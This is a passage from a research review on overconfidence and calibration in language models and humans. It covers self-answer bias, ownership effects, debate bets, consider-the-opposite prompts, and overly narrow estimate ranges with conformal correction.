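Part of the asymmetry could arise because confidence cannot exceed 100%. In the example, a model whose confidence fell from 80% to 37% would be treating the 70% adviser as if it were 87% accurate. If the model gave the adviser's agreement the same weight, its confidence would rise from 80% to 97% instead of 90%. That increase is 1.6 times the correct one, compared with 2.58 times for disagreement. The measured ratio for agreement is even lower, at 1.1, so the upper limit may not explain the whole asymmetry.

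The word "contradiction" is also misleading when the first answer is hidden, because the model can't see that the advice contradicts it. Gemma may have trusted the adviser too much. But when the answer was visible, contrary advice also had about twice the effect it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

### One equation for both effects

Kumaran and colleagues combined the two effects in a single statistical model, which they fitted to Gemma's replies to factual questions with four options. In simplified form:

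log odds of final confidence = constant + a × initial confidence + b × advice + c × shown

"Shown" is 1 if the model can see its first answer and 0 if it can't. "Advice" reflects the adviser's accuracy and whether it agreed, with separate weights for agreement and disagreement. The estimate of c was about 1.4, so letting Gemma see its own answer multiplied the odds it gave that answer by about four. Confidence of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would become 80% (4 to 1).

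In the worked example, the two errors largely offset each other. Contrary advice lowers the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, when it should fall only to 63%. If seeing its own answer then multiplies the odds by four, its confidence rises to 70%, which is 7 points too high.

Something similar happened in the main experiment. The table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct figure, in percentage points:

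| Model | No advice, hidden | No advice, shown | Contrary advice, hidden | Contrary advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the errors almost canceled out when it could see its answer. Contrary advice affected GPT-4o more than seeing its own answer did. When given such advice, GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 83.8% of cases where the answer was visible, nearly as often as when it was hidden (87.9%). A user who disagrees with a chatbot therefore can't assume that it will keep its answer, even if seeing that answer makes it overconfident.

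About half of GPT-4o's underconfidence in hidden answers was present without any advice. GPT-4o also changed 35.2% of its hidden answers without advice, so many of its first answers were unstable. For this model, the −31 figure therefore overstates the effect of contrary advice on hidden answers. The −25 figure understates the effect on visible answers, because the model was 14 points overconfident in them without advice.

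The equation also predicted Gemma's replies to mathematics questions well, although the researchers had fitted it only to factual ones. This suggests the effects aren't specific to one kind of question, but the equation doesn't explain what causes them.

### The same answer from the model or the user

Kumaran and colleagues compared a visible answer with a hidden one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, kept the answer visible and varied who appeared to have given it. A chatbot receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or the model's. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

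They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which Xu and colleagues had also used. They measured confidence in three ways: as the token probability of "true", as a stated percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own:

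| Model | Token probability | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7 | 35 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31 | 12 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| Average | 16 | 18 | 27 |

According to the paper's summary, models give "up to 26% higher confidence" to their own responses. That figure is close to the average for phrases, and for some models the difference was much larger. But the difference in stated confidence was only 2 or 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1 to 3 points for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B on school mathematics problems. A later test on GPT-5.2 found differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods, so the bias is not limited to small or open models.

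In the main experiment, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so at least three of the answers labeled as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the label. The comparison is cleaner because the answers are identical, but a model may respond differently to an answer it actually chose.

The prompts differed in wording as well as in the label. When asking for a percentage or phrase, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The models may have responded to these words as well as to the turn in which the answer appeared.

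### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When they appeared as the user's, the average total ranged from 135% to 243%.

Ownership can't explain why the totals were too high even for the user's answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes that models are suggestible, meaning they tend to accept claims they know little about. When tested, Qwen3-8B typically had higher total confidence in competing answers on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. This fits the explanation, because a model should be more suggestible about things it doesn't know. A high total may therefore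 be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

Suggestibility and ownership could both affect a model's confidence. A model might accept most plausible answers too readily, and even more readily when they appear as its own.

One could divide each confidence figure by the total, as Michael and colleagues did when models' probabilities did not add up to 100%. If a model gave its four options 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the 90% would become 30%. This makes the figures add up to 100% but leaves the order of the options unchanged, so it can't correct a model that rated a wrong option highest.

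### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple correction: after a model answers, put its answer in a user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. This requires no training and could be done in an ordinary chat window by starting a new conversation. It lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for all three methods:

| Method | ECE, answer as the model's | ECE, answer as the user's |
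|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 29 points | 19 points |
| Stated percentage | 61 points | 43 points |
| Phrase | 50 points | 24 points |

The gains varied as much as the bias did. For Qwen3 4B, the expected calibration error (ECE) with phrases fell from 54 points to 13, but for Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE for stated percentages fell only from 41 to 39.

The correction would probably help a user less than these figures suggest. The researchers asked about every option, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. A program that always wrote "25%" would have had an ECE of zero. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), would have been 0.19. Lower is better, and even after the correction the models averaged 0.21 with token probability and 0.35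 with percentages.

Users normally want to know about the one answer a model has chosen, which is right much more often than 25% of the time. Lowering confidence in that answer by 20 points could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The researchers' tests without answer options are closer to this situation. In those tests, the correction reduced the average ECE by 6 to 18 points on MMLU questions and by 8 to 14 points on school mathematics, which is generally less than in the main test.

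The researchers did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the correction makes a model's confidence a better guide to which answers are right or just lowers it overall. The increase in confidence for a model's own answers was largely independent of whether they were correct, which suggests that the correction just lowers confidence overall.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that labelling an error as coming from a different source can help models point it out. They planted a mistake, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In other conditions, they repeated the mistake in a message from the user, a tool or a memory record. With the most effective label, models explicitly rejected the mistake 23 to 93 percentage points more often in ten of twelve tests. The other two tests showed no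 significant improvement.

But only the prompts with outside labels repeated the mistake just before the request to check it, so some of the improvement may come from drawing attention to the claim. Chen and colleagues ran a further test on one model and found that marking off the claim without giving it a new role accounted for part of the effect. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so more explicit corrections did not mean more correct answers.

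Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues (2015) showed people their own arguments about logic problems as if someone else had written them. About half of the participants noticed, and the researchers excluded them. More than half of the others rejected their own argument. The excluded participants tended to be better at the logic problems, so the result may apply mainly to people who were paying less attention.

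### Could ownership explain why withholding the answers helps?

Xu and colleagues found that models were less overconfident on hard quizzes when they estimated their scores without answering the questions (AFCE), possibly because they then had no answers of their own to favor.

The size of the effect is plausible. On expert physics, GPT-4o's estimate was 13 points lower when it did not also answer the questions. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's confidence was 14 points too high when it could see its own answer and got no advice. But the two figures measure different things. A general preference for its own answers also would not explain why AFCE lowered GPT-4o's estimates mainly on expert questions.

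The results for Llama fit this explanation less well. Leaving out the answers reduced Llama-3-70B's average ECE by 10 points compared with the quiz. But Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version, stated only 2 points more confidence in its own answers than in the user's. Unless the two versions differ considerably, ownership is unlikely to explain most of the improvement for Llama.

At least two other explanations are possible. Any set of proposed answers might raise a suggestible model's estimate, whoever gave them. Or the model might give a higher estimate simply because the prompt refers to answers it has already given, as Xu and colleagues' quiz prompt did.

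An experiment with four versions of the same quiz could distinguish these explanations. The table shows whether each one predicts a low or high estimate:

| What the model sees | Favors its own answers | Accepts any proposed answers | Influenced by being told it has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | low | low | low |
| Its answers, labeled as its own | high | high | high |
| "xx" in place of its answers | low | low | high |
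| Its answers, labeled as the user's | low | high | low |

The researchers would need to keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible and use both easy and expert questions. They should also repeat each version on many quizzes of similar difficulty. They could then check whether the lower estimates track the model's actual scores more closely or are just lower on every quiz.

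## Asking for reasons why the answer might be wrong

Asking people why their answer might be wrong is a simple remedy for trusting it because it is their own. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. Anyone can try it on a chatbot by adding one sentence to the prompt. In the original experiments with people, it reduced overconfidence by a few percentage points. In language models, it made confidence grow more slowly during a debate, but the two main studies did not test whether it helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

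### One reason for, one reason against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people become overconfident because they rely on evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. They had 73 volunteers answer ten questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and state a probability from 50% to 100%. For the next ten questions, the volunteers first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. These are the results for the 68 people who used the scale properly:

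| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, or more than two thirds. But 4.0 of those points came from people getting more answers right, and only 2.3 from lower confidence. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, so some of the improvement may have been due to chance.

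In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason, or one of each. The table compares their answers with and without the reasons. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| Reasons requested | People | Correct (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
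|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 66 | 62.4 → 62.2 | 72.2 → 71.6 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 55 | 63.8 → 65.3 | 71.3 → 70.4 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5 → 64.6 | 71.2 → 70.3 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

There is only weak evidence that contradicting reasons work better alone than together with supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons help, because the calibration score improved significantly only in the group that gave contradicting reasons alone. But the score improved by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that gave one reason of each kind, and average confidence fell by 0.9 points in both. Another group of 44 people, who gave one reason for each option before choosing, did not improve, which gives some support to the idea that contradicting reasons work better alone.

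The group that wrote supporting reasons matters most for later work. Its calibration did not improve, which suggests that effort alone is not enough, since writing a reason takes effort whichever side it supports. Koriat and colleagues think supporting reasons did not help because people already have them in mind when they judge their answers.

### The opposite and the unknown

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the idea on two other tasks, evaluating new evidence on a social issue and testing an impression of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One likely reason is that imagining the opposite result gives people something specific to do, while an instruction to be fair is little help to people who already believe they are being fair. The experiments did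 not compare confidence with accuracy, so they do not show how much the method reduces overconfidence.

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) argue that people also neglect the evidence they lack. For example, someone judging whether a company will succeed may weigh its good products against its debts without considering that they know nothing about its competitors. In the first study, people listed their thoughts while answering trivia questions, and those who thought more about what they did not know were less overconfident. Because this could simply mean that cautious people think more about unknowns, the researchers ran two further studies in which they asked people to list unknowns before stating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative answer did. Listing unknowns lowered confidence on topics where people were overconfident,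 but not on those where they were well calibrated or underconfident.

### When the method fails in people

Many people find it hard to give reasons against their own answers. Of the 66 people whom Koriat and colleagues asked for a contradicting reason, 11 gave only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. People who had to give one reason of each kind often wrote a contradicting reason that merely qualified the supporting one.

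The method has also failed with professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers set goals for their cases and stated how confident they were of achieving them. Some also had to give reasons why they might fall short, but this did not improve their calibration. Perhaps they had already considered these reasons, since anticipating the other side's arguments is part of a lawyer's job.

Asking for too many reasons why an answer might be wrong can make people more confident in it. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1991 that people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are. Someone who struggles to find ten reasons against an answer may therefore conclude that there is little to say against it. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that asking people to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently increased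 their hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been likely all along.

A language model would probably not fail in this way, because it can write ten objections to almost anything. But when a person struggles to find an objection, that can be a sign that the answer is right. If a model objects as fluently to its right answers as to its wrong ones, how easily it objects doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

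### Asking a chatbot "could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, suggests using the human method on language models because their training text contains many counterarguments that they leave out of a first reply. The method is to send the question "could you be wrong?" after the model has answered. Hills demonstrates it with three conversations with GPT-4o from July 2025:

| Request | First reply | After "could you be wrong?" |
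|---|---|---|
| Assign the name Sara or John to words such as "home" and "career" | Sara for all the home and family words, John for all the work words | noted that it had followed gender stereotypes |
| Answer a medical question about a disorder of an invented organ | chose one of the patients described, though "I don't know" was an option | noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional |
| Describe the "too much choice" effect | described the effect and a famous experiment with jam | mentioned failed replications and publication bias |

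The third example is probably the most useful to an ordinary user. The first reply did not mention the controversy over the effect, although a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero. Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In the demonstrations, Hills examined the content of replies but did not ask for a confidence figure or count how often the models were right, so the paper does not show whether the question improves calibration. Hills also does not report whether GPT-4o went on to choose the right option in the medical example.

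All three first replies also had a known fault. Testing whether the question detects faults would require asking it after good replies as well. GPT-4o began its second reply with "Yes" in all three examples, and if it also does so after correct answers, the user can't learn anything from the "Yes". It might also withdraw an answer simply because the question sounds like doubt, since models can give too much weight to contrary advice.

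Language models show what psychologists call omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, in moral dilemmas. When Hills asked GPT-4o about one of its moral choices, it listed more familiar biases and left this one out. It named omission bias only after Hills repeated the question, and then as one of many biases. A long enough list will usually include the real fault, but a user who does not already know the fault cannot tell which item it is.

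### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* does measure confidence. Between February and May 2025, the researchers had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy proposals, such as a single carbon market for the G20 countries. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately bet from 0 to 100 to indicate their estimated chance of winning.

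Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' bets should add up to 100 and the average bet over all debates should be 50. The researchers could therefore measure average overconfidence without knowing who had won. This was useful because their panel of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38% of the debates between different models.

They ran 60 debates in each main condition. In most conditions, the opponent was a copy of the same model:

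| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies, told that they are equally competent | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| The same, with bets made public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Copies, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
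| Copies, asked to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Copies, third-person version of that request | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |

The models were overconfident before they read the other side's arguments, and became more so as they read them. In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win. Models debating a copy of themselves raised their bets even when they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

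People are overconfident in debates too. The researchers cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, while the models' opening bets averaged 73%. The standard deviation was 35 points for the students and 8 for the models, so the models again used a much narrower range of figures.

The model and its opponent write their speeches at the same time, so whenever the model bets, it has read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This could explain why the bets start high, but not why they rise, because the imbalance matters less as the debate goes on, and by the closing bet the model has read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's.

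The betting rules are another possible cause. The winner receives both bets. If this includes the return of its own bet, its profit is only the other model's bet, so betting more never increases its profit and the best bet is zero. If both bets are profit, any model with a better than even chance of winning should bet 100. Neither version rewards a model for betting its real probability of winning, unlike the payment rule that Sun and colleagues used with people. One model wrote that it would "bet the maximum amount" because its copy would surely do the same.

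Such strategies probably explain only a small part of the overconfidence. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the bets with the models' private reasoning, and it flagged between 3% and 12% of bets as higher than the reasoning justified. This check is rough, because at most about half of the reasoning contained a number to compare with the bet.

### Considering how the opponent could win

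In their version of considering the opposite, the researchers told models to think about why they would win, but also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". This prompt is closest to the condition in which Koriat and colleagues asked people for one reason for their answer and one against it. With the prompt, the average bet rose by 3.1 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with a rise of 11.1 points when copies debated each other without it.

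Comparing the rises from opening to closing bets overstates the prompt's effect, because the opening bets were 3 points higher with the prompt than without it. The closing bets are a better measure because they come after all the deliberation. They averaged 70.1 with the prompt and 75.2 without it. The correct average was 50, so the prompt removed about a fifth of the final overconfidence.

The effect also varied between models. With the prompt, the closing bets of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 88 to 73, and those of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 86 to 73. But closing bets rose for three of the ten models, including DeepSeek's chat model, whose bets went from 62 to 70.

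Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled worked about as well. The closing bets averaged 70.6, although this prompt did not ask for reasons. The improvement may therefore come from reminding a model that it could lose rather than from the arguments it considers.

The third-person version had the models reason from another perspective. The researchers consider it a weaker remedy because the bets rose by 5.7 points instead of 11.1. But the bets also started higher, at 71.0, and ended at 76.7, slightly above the 75.2 without any remedy. Much of this difference comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bets varied widely. Without that model, the closing averages are about 78 in both conditions, so the third-person version did not lower the models' final confidence.

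Stating the correct probability worked best, but it has little practical use because someone who already knew a model's chance of being right would not need to ask for its confidence.

### Lower confidence everywhere, or only in wrong answers

A prompt can reduce overconfidence in two ways, one much more useful to a user than the other. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. One prompt lowers its confidence in every answer to 70%. Another leaves its confidence in the right answers at 90% and lowers its confidence in the wrong ones to about 23%.

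| | Before | Lowered everywhere | Lowered only where wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 20 points | 0 | 14 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both prompts eliminate overconfidence, and the first gives a lower ECE. But the user could get the same result as the first prompt by subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure. Only the second prompt helps the user identify which answers to doubt.

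In people, the evidence for a selective effect is mixed. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, a measure of resolution rose from 0.009 to 0.018 when people listed reasons, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their analysis of the reasons suggests that the effect is mostly general. Confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Writing down objections made people less confident overall, but they were about as confident in answers to which they had strong objections as in answers to which they had weak ones.

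Listing unknowns seems more selective, since in Walters and colleagues' studies it lowered confidence mainly on topics where people were overconfident. But it could do that without lowering confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones within a topic.

Neither study can settle this question for models. Hills did not measure confidence, and the debates had no reliable winners, so only the average bet could be checked for accuracy. The existing data might still allow a rough test. The AI judges awarded 72% of the debates between different models to the side opposing the proposal. If that side really has an advantage, a selective prompt should lower the supporting side's bets more than the opposing side's. The researchers do not report bets by side.

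Qwen3-8B's total confidence in competing answers tended to be higher when it was wrong, which is indirect evidence that considering alternatives can help a model detect its errors. But the model rated each alternative separately instead of arguing against an answer it had given.

Researchers could settle the question by repeating Koriat and colleagues' second experiment with language models. A model would answer questions with known answers, write a reason for its answer, a reason against it, or one of each, and then state its confidence. The condition with only supporting reasons would show whether writing more text is enough to change confidence, a possibility the debate experiment could not rule out. AUROC would show whether writing reasons against an answer lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on correct ones.

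### Debiasing instructions that backfire

Instructions meant to reduce bias can also make a model's judgments worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave such instructions to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released in 2024. They tested four groups of biases and compared the models' scores with the instructions to their scores under prompts that contained only the trigger for the bias:

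| Group | Example | Change with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | an estimate follows an irrelevant number in the question | −4.4 points |
| Information processing | a choice between two texts depends on their order | about −1 point |
| Social | a stereotype fills a gap in the information | +5.9 points |
| Response | the model picks the first option listed | +40.5 points |

The instructions helped most when the bias had an obvious fix. A model that tends to pick the first option can pick it less often, but a model whose estimate was influenced by an irrelevant number would have to work out what it would have estimated without that number.

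The decline for judgment is small and may not reflect an increase in bias. For these questions, Huang and colleagues counted a reply as accurate if it was the same with the trigger as without it, so an instruction that changed the model's replies without making them more biased would also lower accuracy.

The experiment also does not test considering the opposite. One of its instructions, "Think carefully and base your decision only on objective facts", resembles the instruction to be fair that Lord and colleagues found less effective in people than considering the opposite. The experiment does not measure overconfidence either. Huang and colleagues list overconfidence among the social biases, but their questions for that group are about stereotypes.

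Adjusting the internal states of Llama and Qwen, instead of giving them instructions, lowered the rate of biased replies to judgment questions by an average of 28%. It hardly affected Llama's other abilities, but Qwen's average score on 25 ordinary tests fell by 19 percentage points.

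## Ranges that are too narrow, and asking for several estimates

When an answer is a number, a person who considers why it could be wrong must also decide how far off it could be. In the usual test of overprecision, people give ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

Moore and Healy point out that the share of ranges that actually contain the true value, or hit rate, is typically below half. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, average hit rates were between 30% and 34% across conditions. When people estimated the same quantities again, in some cases after considering why their first estimate might be wrong, the hit rates were barely higher, at 31% to 35%.

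*The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts a 2004 finding by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they estimated its low and high ends separately. The single ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the ranges built from separate estimates. One explanation is that thinking about each end makes people search their memory twice.

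People also judge ranges better than they produce them. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, their confidence in a range that someone else supplies is well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to small mental samples. Suppose that someone thinks of a few plausible values and gives the lowest and highest as the range. If the truth is like one more draw from the same source, a range based on n values contains it with probability:

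hit rate = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Three values give a hit rate of 50%, and five give 67%. A person could therefore have sound knowledge and still produce ranges that are much too narrow.

### Giving every part of the scale a probability

In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge proposed a remedy that makes people consider values they would otherwise leave out. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes one of their tasks, in which people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Some gave a 90% range, and some gave its two ends separately. Others saw the whole scale divided into nine intervals, such as "below 40°F" and "40–49°F", and gave each a probability, totaling 100%.

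The researcher then calculates a range from these probabilities. If someone gives 5% to temperatures below 40°F, 85% to those from 40 to 69°F and 10% to the 70s, cutting off 5% at each end leaves a 90% range from 40°F to about 75°F. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran reports significantly higher hit rates with this method than with either of the others.

The method does not eliminate overprecision. Moore and Healy's students were still overprecise when they spread probabilities over every possible quiz score. Some of the improvement may come from the layout, because people tend to give some probability to every interval they see. That would widen their ranges even if they had not thought about the extremes.

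Hu and Simmons (2023) found that writing out a full distribution usually made people more overconfident in their predictions, such as who would win a game. This is compatible with the method widening people's ranges, because a person can give a wider range of possible scores and still become surer of the winner. A remedy for narrow ranges may therefore not help with confidence in a single answer.

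### How often models' ranges contain the truth

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave the range test to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models for an estimate and a 95% range on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from survey data and other databases, choosing figures that were unlikely to appear in published text.

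The ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 10%. Opus also made better estimates, with a median error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 91% for Haiku. A model that knows little can still pass the test by giving wide ranges, but Haiku's ranges were far too narrow.

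The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It used the term "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports usually covers only the random error from questioning a limited number of people. A model that imitated such reports would give a very narrow range even if its estimate of the figure was uncertain.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by telling models to express their uncertainty about the true population figure. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, for full probability distributions over 178 statistics. The models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs. In finance, even for the best models, a range had to extend three standard deviations from the mean to include 80% of the true values, whereas 1.3 are enough for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

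Hobor and colleagues' test also covered health and jobs, and every model was severely overconfident overall. The models and questions differed as well as the prompts, so finding out how much the wording matters would require testing both prompts on the same models and questions.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers were given as exponents of ten, so the correct answer to the pennies problem, 13, means about ten trillion. The models' ranges should have contained the correct answer 99% of the time, but did so about 65% of the time.

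The researchers varied how sure the models had to be, which should have changed the width of the ranges. For GPT-4o mini they also calculated ranges from token probabilities:

| Requested hit rate | Hit rate of written ranges | Hit rate of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The ranges the model wrote contained the correct answer hardly more often when a higher confidence level was requested. A user who asks this model for a 99% range instead of a 90% range is therefore hardly more likely to get one that contains the answer.

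The token probabilities implied wider ranges than the ones the model wrote, so the model had information about its uncertainty that those ranges left out. But the model could reason briefly before writing a range, whereas the token probabilities came from an immediate one-number reply. The brief reasoning may have made the model too sure.

### Why the hit rate stays the same

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but sees only a random slice of it each time it replies. It then treats the slice as the whole distribution. If the slice contains a share s of the probability:

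actual hit rate = s × requested hit rate

If s is 65%, asking for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges would produce hit rates of 59%, 62% and 64%. These are close to GPT-4o mini's hit rates, and the pattern resembles the effect of the small mental samples that may explain why people's ranges are too narrow.

A simpler explanation, which fits about as well, is that the model may write much the same range whatever confidence level it is asked for. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if their theory is right, asking the model many times and combining the extreme ends of its replies would give correct ranges. They do not report testing this method, and they call the theory an assumption.

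### Widening the ranges afterward

Both research groups corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on similar questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen its future ranges. For 99% ranges, Epstein and colleagues calculated how far each of 500 practice answers lay outside the model's range, sorted these distances from smallest to largest and took the 496th. Extending both ends of every new range by that distance brought the hit rates close to the requested ones.

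Hobor and colleagues adjusted the widening to the width of the model's own range:

new range = estimate ± q × width of the old range

They report that q was usually between 2 and 5 and conclude that the ranges had to be two to five times as wide. But the formula extends the range q widths from the estimate in each direction, so the new range is 2q times as wide, or four to ten times. If q is 3, a range of 27% to 33% around an estimate of 30% becomes 12% to 48%.

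They calculated q separately for each subject and model setting, from at most about 30 questions. With so few questions, the formula for a 95% range selects the largest error, so one unusually bad estimate determines the width of every new range. They recommend at least 15 practice questions, but the method cannot guarantee 95% coverage with fewer than 19.

The guarantee also applies only on average over questions like the practice ones. Epstein and colleagues' version adds the same distance to every range, so it can make ranges for easy questions too wide and leave ranges for hard questions too narrow. It corrects a model's average overprecision but doesn't make the model better at identifying which of its estimates are less reliable.

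### Longer reasoning and reasoning models

Reasoning models generally do better than other models in comparisons. On LifeEval, reasoning models' confidence followed the true chance more closely than chat models' did. Renda and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini had the best overall scores for their distributions, although these scores reward accurate estimates as well as suitable widths. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, and the advantage grew with model size.

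Reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so some researchers have instead varied a single model's reasoning budget, the maximum number of tokens it may use before answering. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that larger budgets induce overconfidence. Other experiments mostly found little effect. Hobor and colleagues ran their nine reasoning models at up to three reasoning settings. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but the hit rate did not change significantly. It did improve some models' estimates. For example, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the low setting to 39% at the medium one.

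Several models also refused or failed to answer more often at the low-effort setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions there because it ran out of tokens, so its low-effort results come from the other 11%, which were probably easier.

Renda and colleagues also found that the reasoning setting had no important effect on o4-mini. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports that models became better calibrated as they reasoned, but forcing them to keep reasoning did not necessarily improve calibration further. The authors think the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

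The strongest evidence that reasoning can harm calibration comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and asked how confident the reports' authors were in each, from "low" to "very high". Without reasoning, the model's average rating was 6% too high. With a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, its average was 21% too high. On a similar task about possible causes of cancer, the excess grew from 16% without reasoning to 36% with a budget of 320 tokens.

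In this task, however, Gemini was predicting the scientists' confidence, not reporting confidence in its own answers. It could overrate their certainty while being quite unsure of its prediction. Reasoning also had an irregular effect on accuracy, which for the climate statements was 42% without reasoning, rose to 45% with a small budget, fell to 36% at 768 tokens and returned to 42% at the maximum of 24,576. Lacombe and colleagues still show that reasoning can make a model's judgments more extreme without making them more accurate.

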